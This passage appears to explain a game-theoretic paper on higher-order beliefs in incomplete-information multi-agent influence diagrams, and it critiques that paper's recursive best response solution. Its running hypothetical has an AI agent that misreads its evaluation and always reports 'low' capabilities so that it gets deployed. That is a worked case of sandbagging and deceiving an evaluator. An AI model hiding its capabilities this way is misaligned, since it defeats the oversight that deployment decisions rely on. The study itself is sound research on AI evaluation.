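The AI agent may also be wrong about what the person is trying to do. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, AAMAS 2025) provides a way to describe such situations. A *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID, represents a game as a network of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows that show what affects what and what each player sees. Ordinary MAIDs assume that everyone knows the diagram. In the *incomplete-information* version, each player has beliefs about which diagram is correct and about what the others believe, and these beliefs needn't come from a common prior.

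In a hypothetical example, an AI agent has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The agent knows its capabilities and reports "high" or "low" to a human evaluator, who then decides whether to deploy it. The evaluator can see the agent's true capabilities and is testing its honesty. The agent gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. She gets 1 for deploying an honest agent, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

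The agent is mistaken about its situation. It is certain that the evaluator is testing for dangerous capabilities, sees only its report, and gets 1 from deploying a weak agent and −5 from deploying a strong one. It also believes that all this is common knowledge. No common prior can produce both players' beliefs. The agent gives the true situation probability zero in every case, so a prior that fits its beliefs must do the same, but the evaluator is certain of the true situation.

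A Nash equilibrium still exists, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that it can be unrealistic. Suppose the agent always reports "low". The evaluator deploys it only if the report is true, but her strategy must also cover the situation that the agent imagines. She is certain that this situation isn't real, so any behaviour there is a best response, including deciding by coin toss. If she would toss a coin there, the agent can't do better than always reporting "low", so the two strategies are in equilibrium.

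But the agent has no reason to expect the evaluator to toss a coin. It imagines an evaluator who knows that it always reports "low". Deploying the agent would give her 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so if she were rational she would always deploy it. The equilibrium therefore requires the agent to expect behaviour that is irrational given what the agent assumes about her.

Their alternative, the *recursive best response*, gives each player finitely many layers of beliefs and works upwards from the lowest. Foxabbott and colleagues note the parallel with interactive POMDPs, an earlier framework for agents that model one another while acting in a world they only partly observe. In the example, the steps are:

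1. At the lowest layer, the agent thinks the evaluator expects it to report truthfully.
2. Given that expectation and the payoffs the agent imagines, she deploys it only if it reports "low".
3. The agent therefore always reports "low" and expects her to deploy it every time.
4. The real evaluator foresees this. She checks its true capabilities and deploys it only when the report is honest.

The agent is deployed 90 per cent of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.8. It would have got 1 if it had always told the truth.

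Foxabbott and colleagues' claim that this solution respects common knowledge of rationality seems too strong, because the truthful agent in step 1 isn't choosing a best response to anything. Its behaviour is assumed, like level-0 behaviour in a level-k model, and the prediction depends on that assumption. If the imagined evaluator instead expects the agent to report at random, she learns nothing from the report, deploying is worth 0.4 to her whatever the report is, and she always deploys. The agent then no longer has any reason to prefer "low", so the method doesn't determine whether it hides its capabilities.
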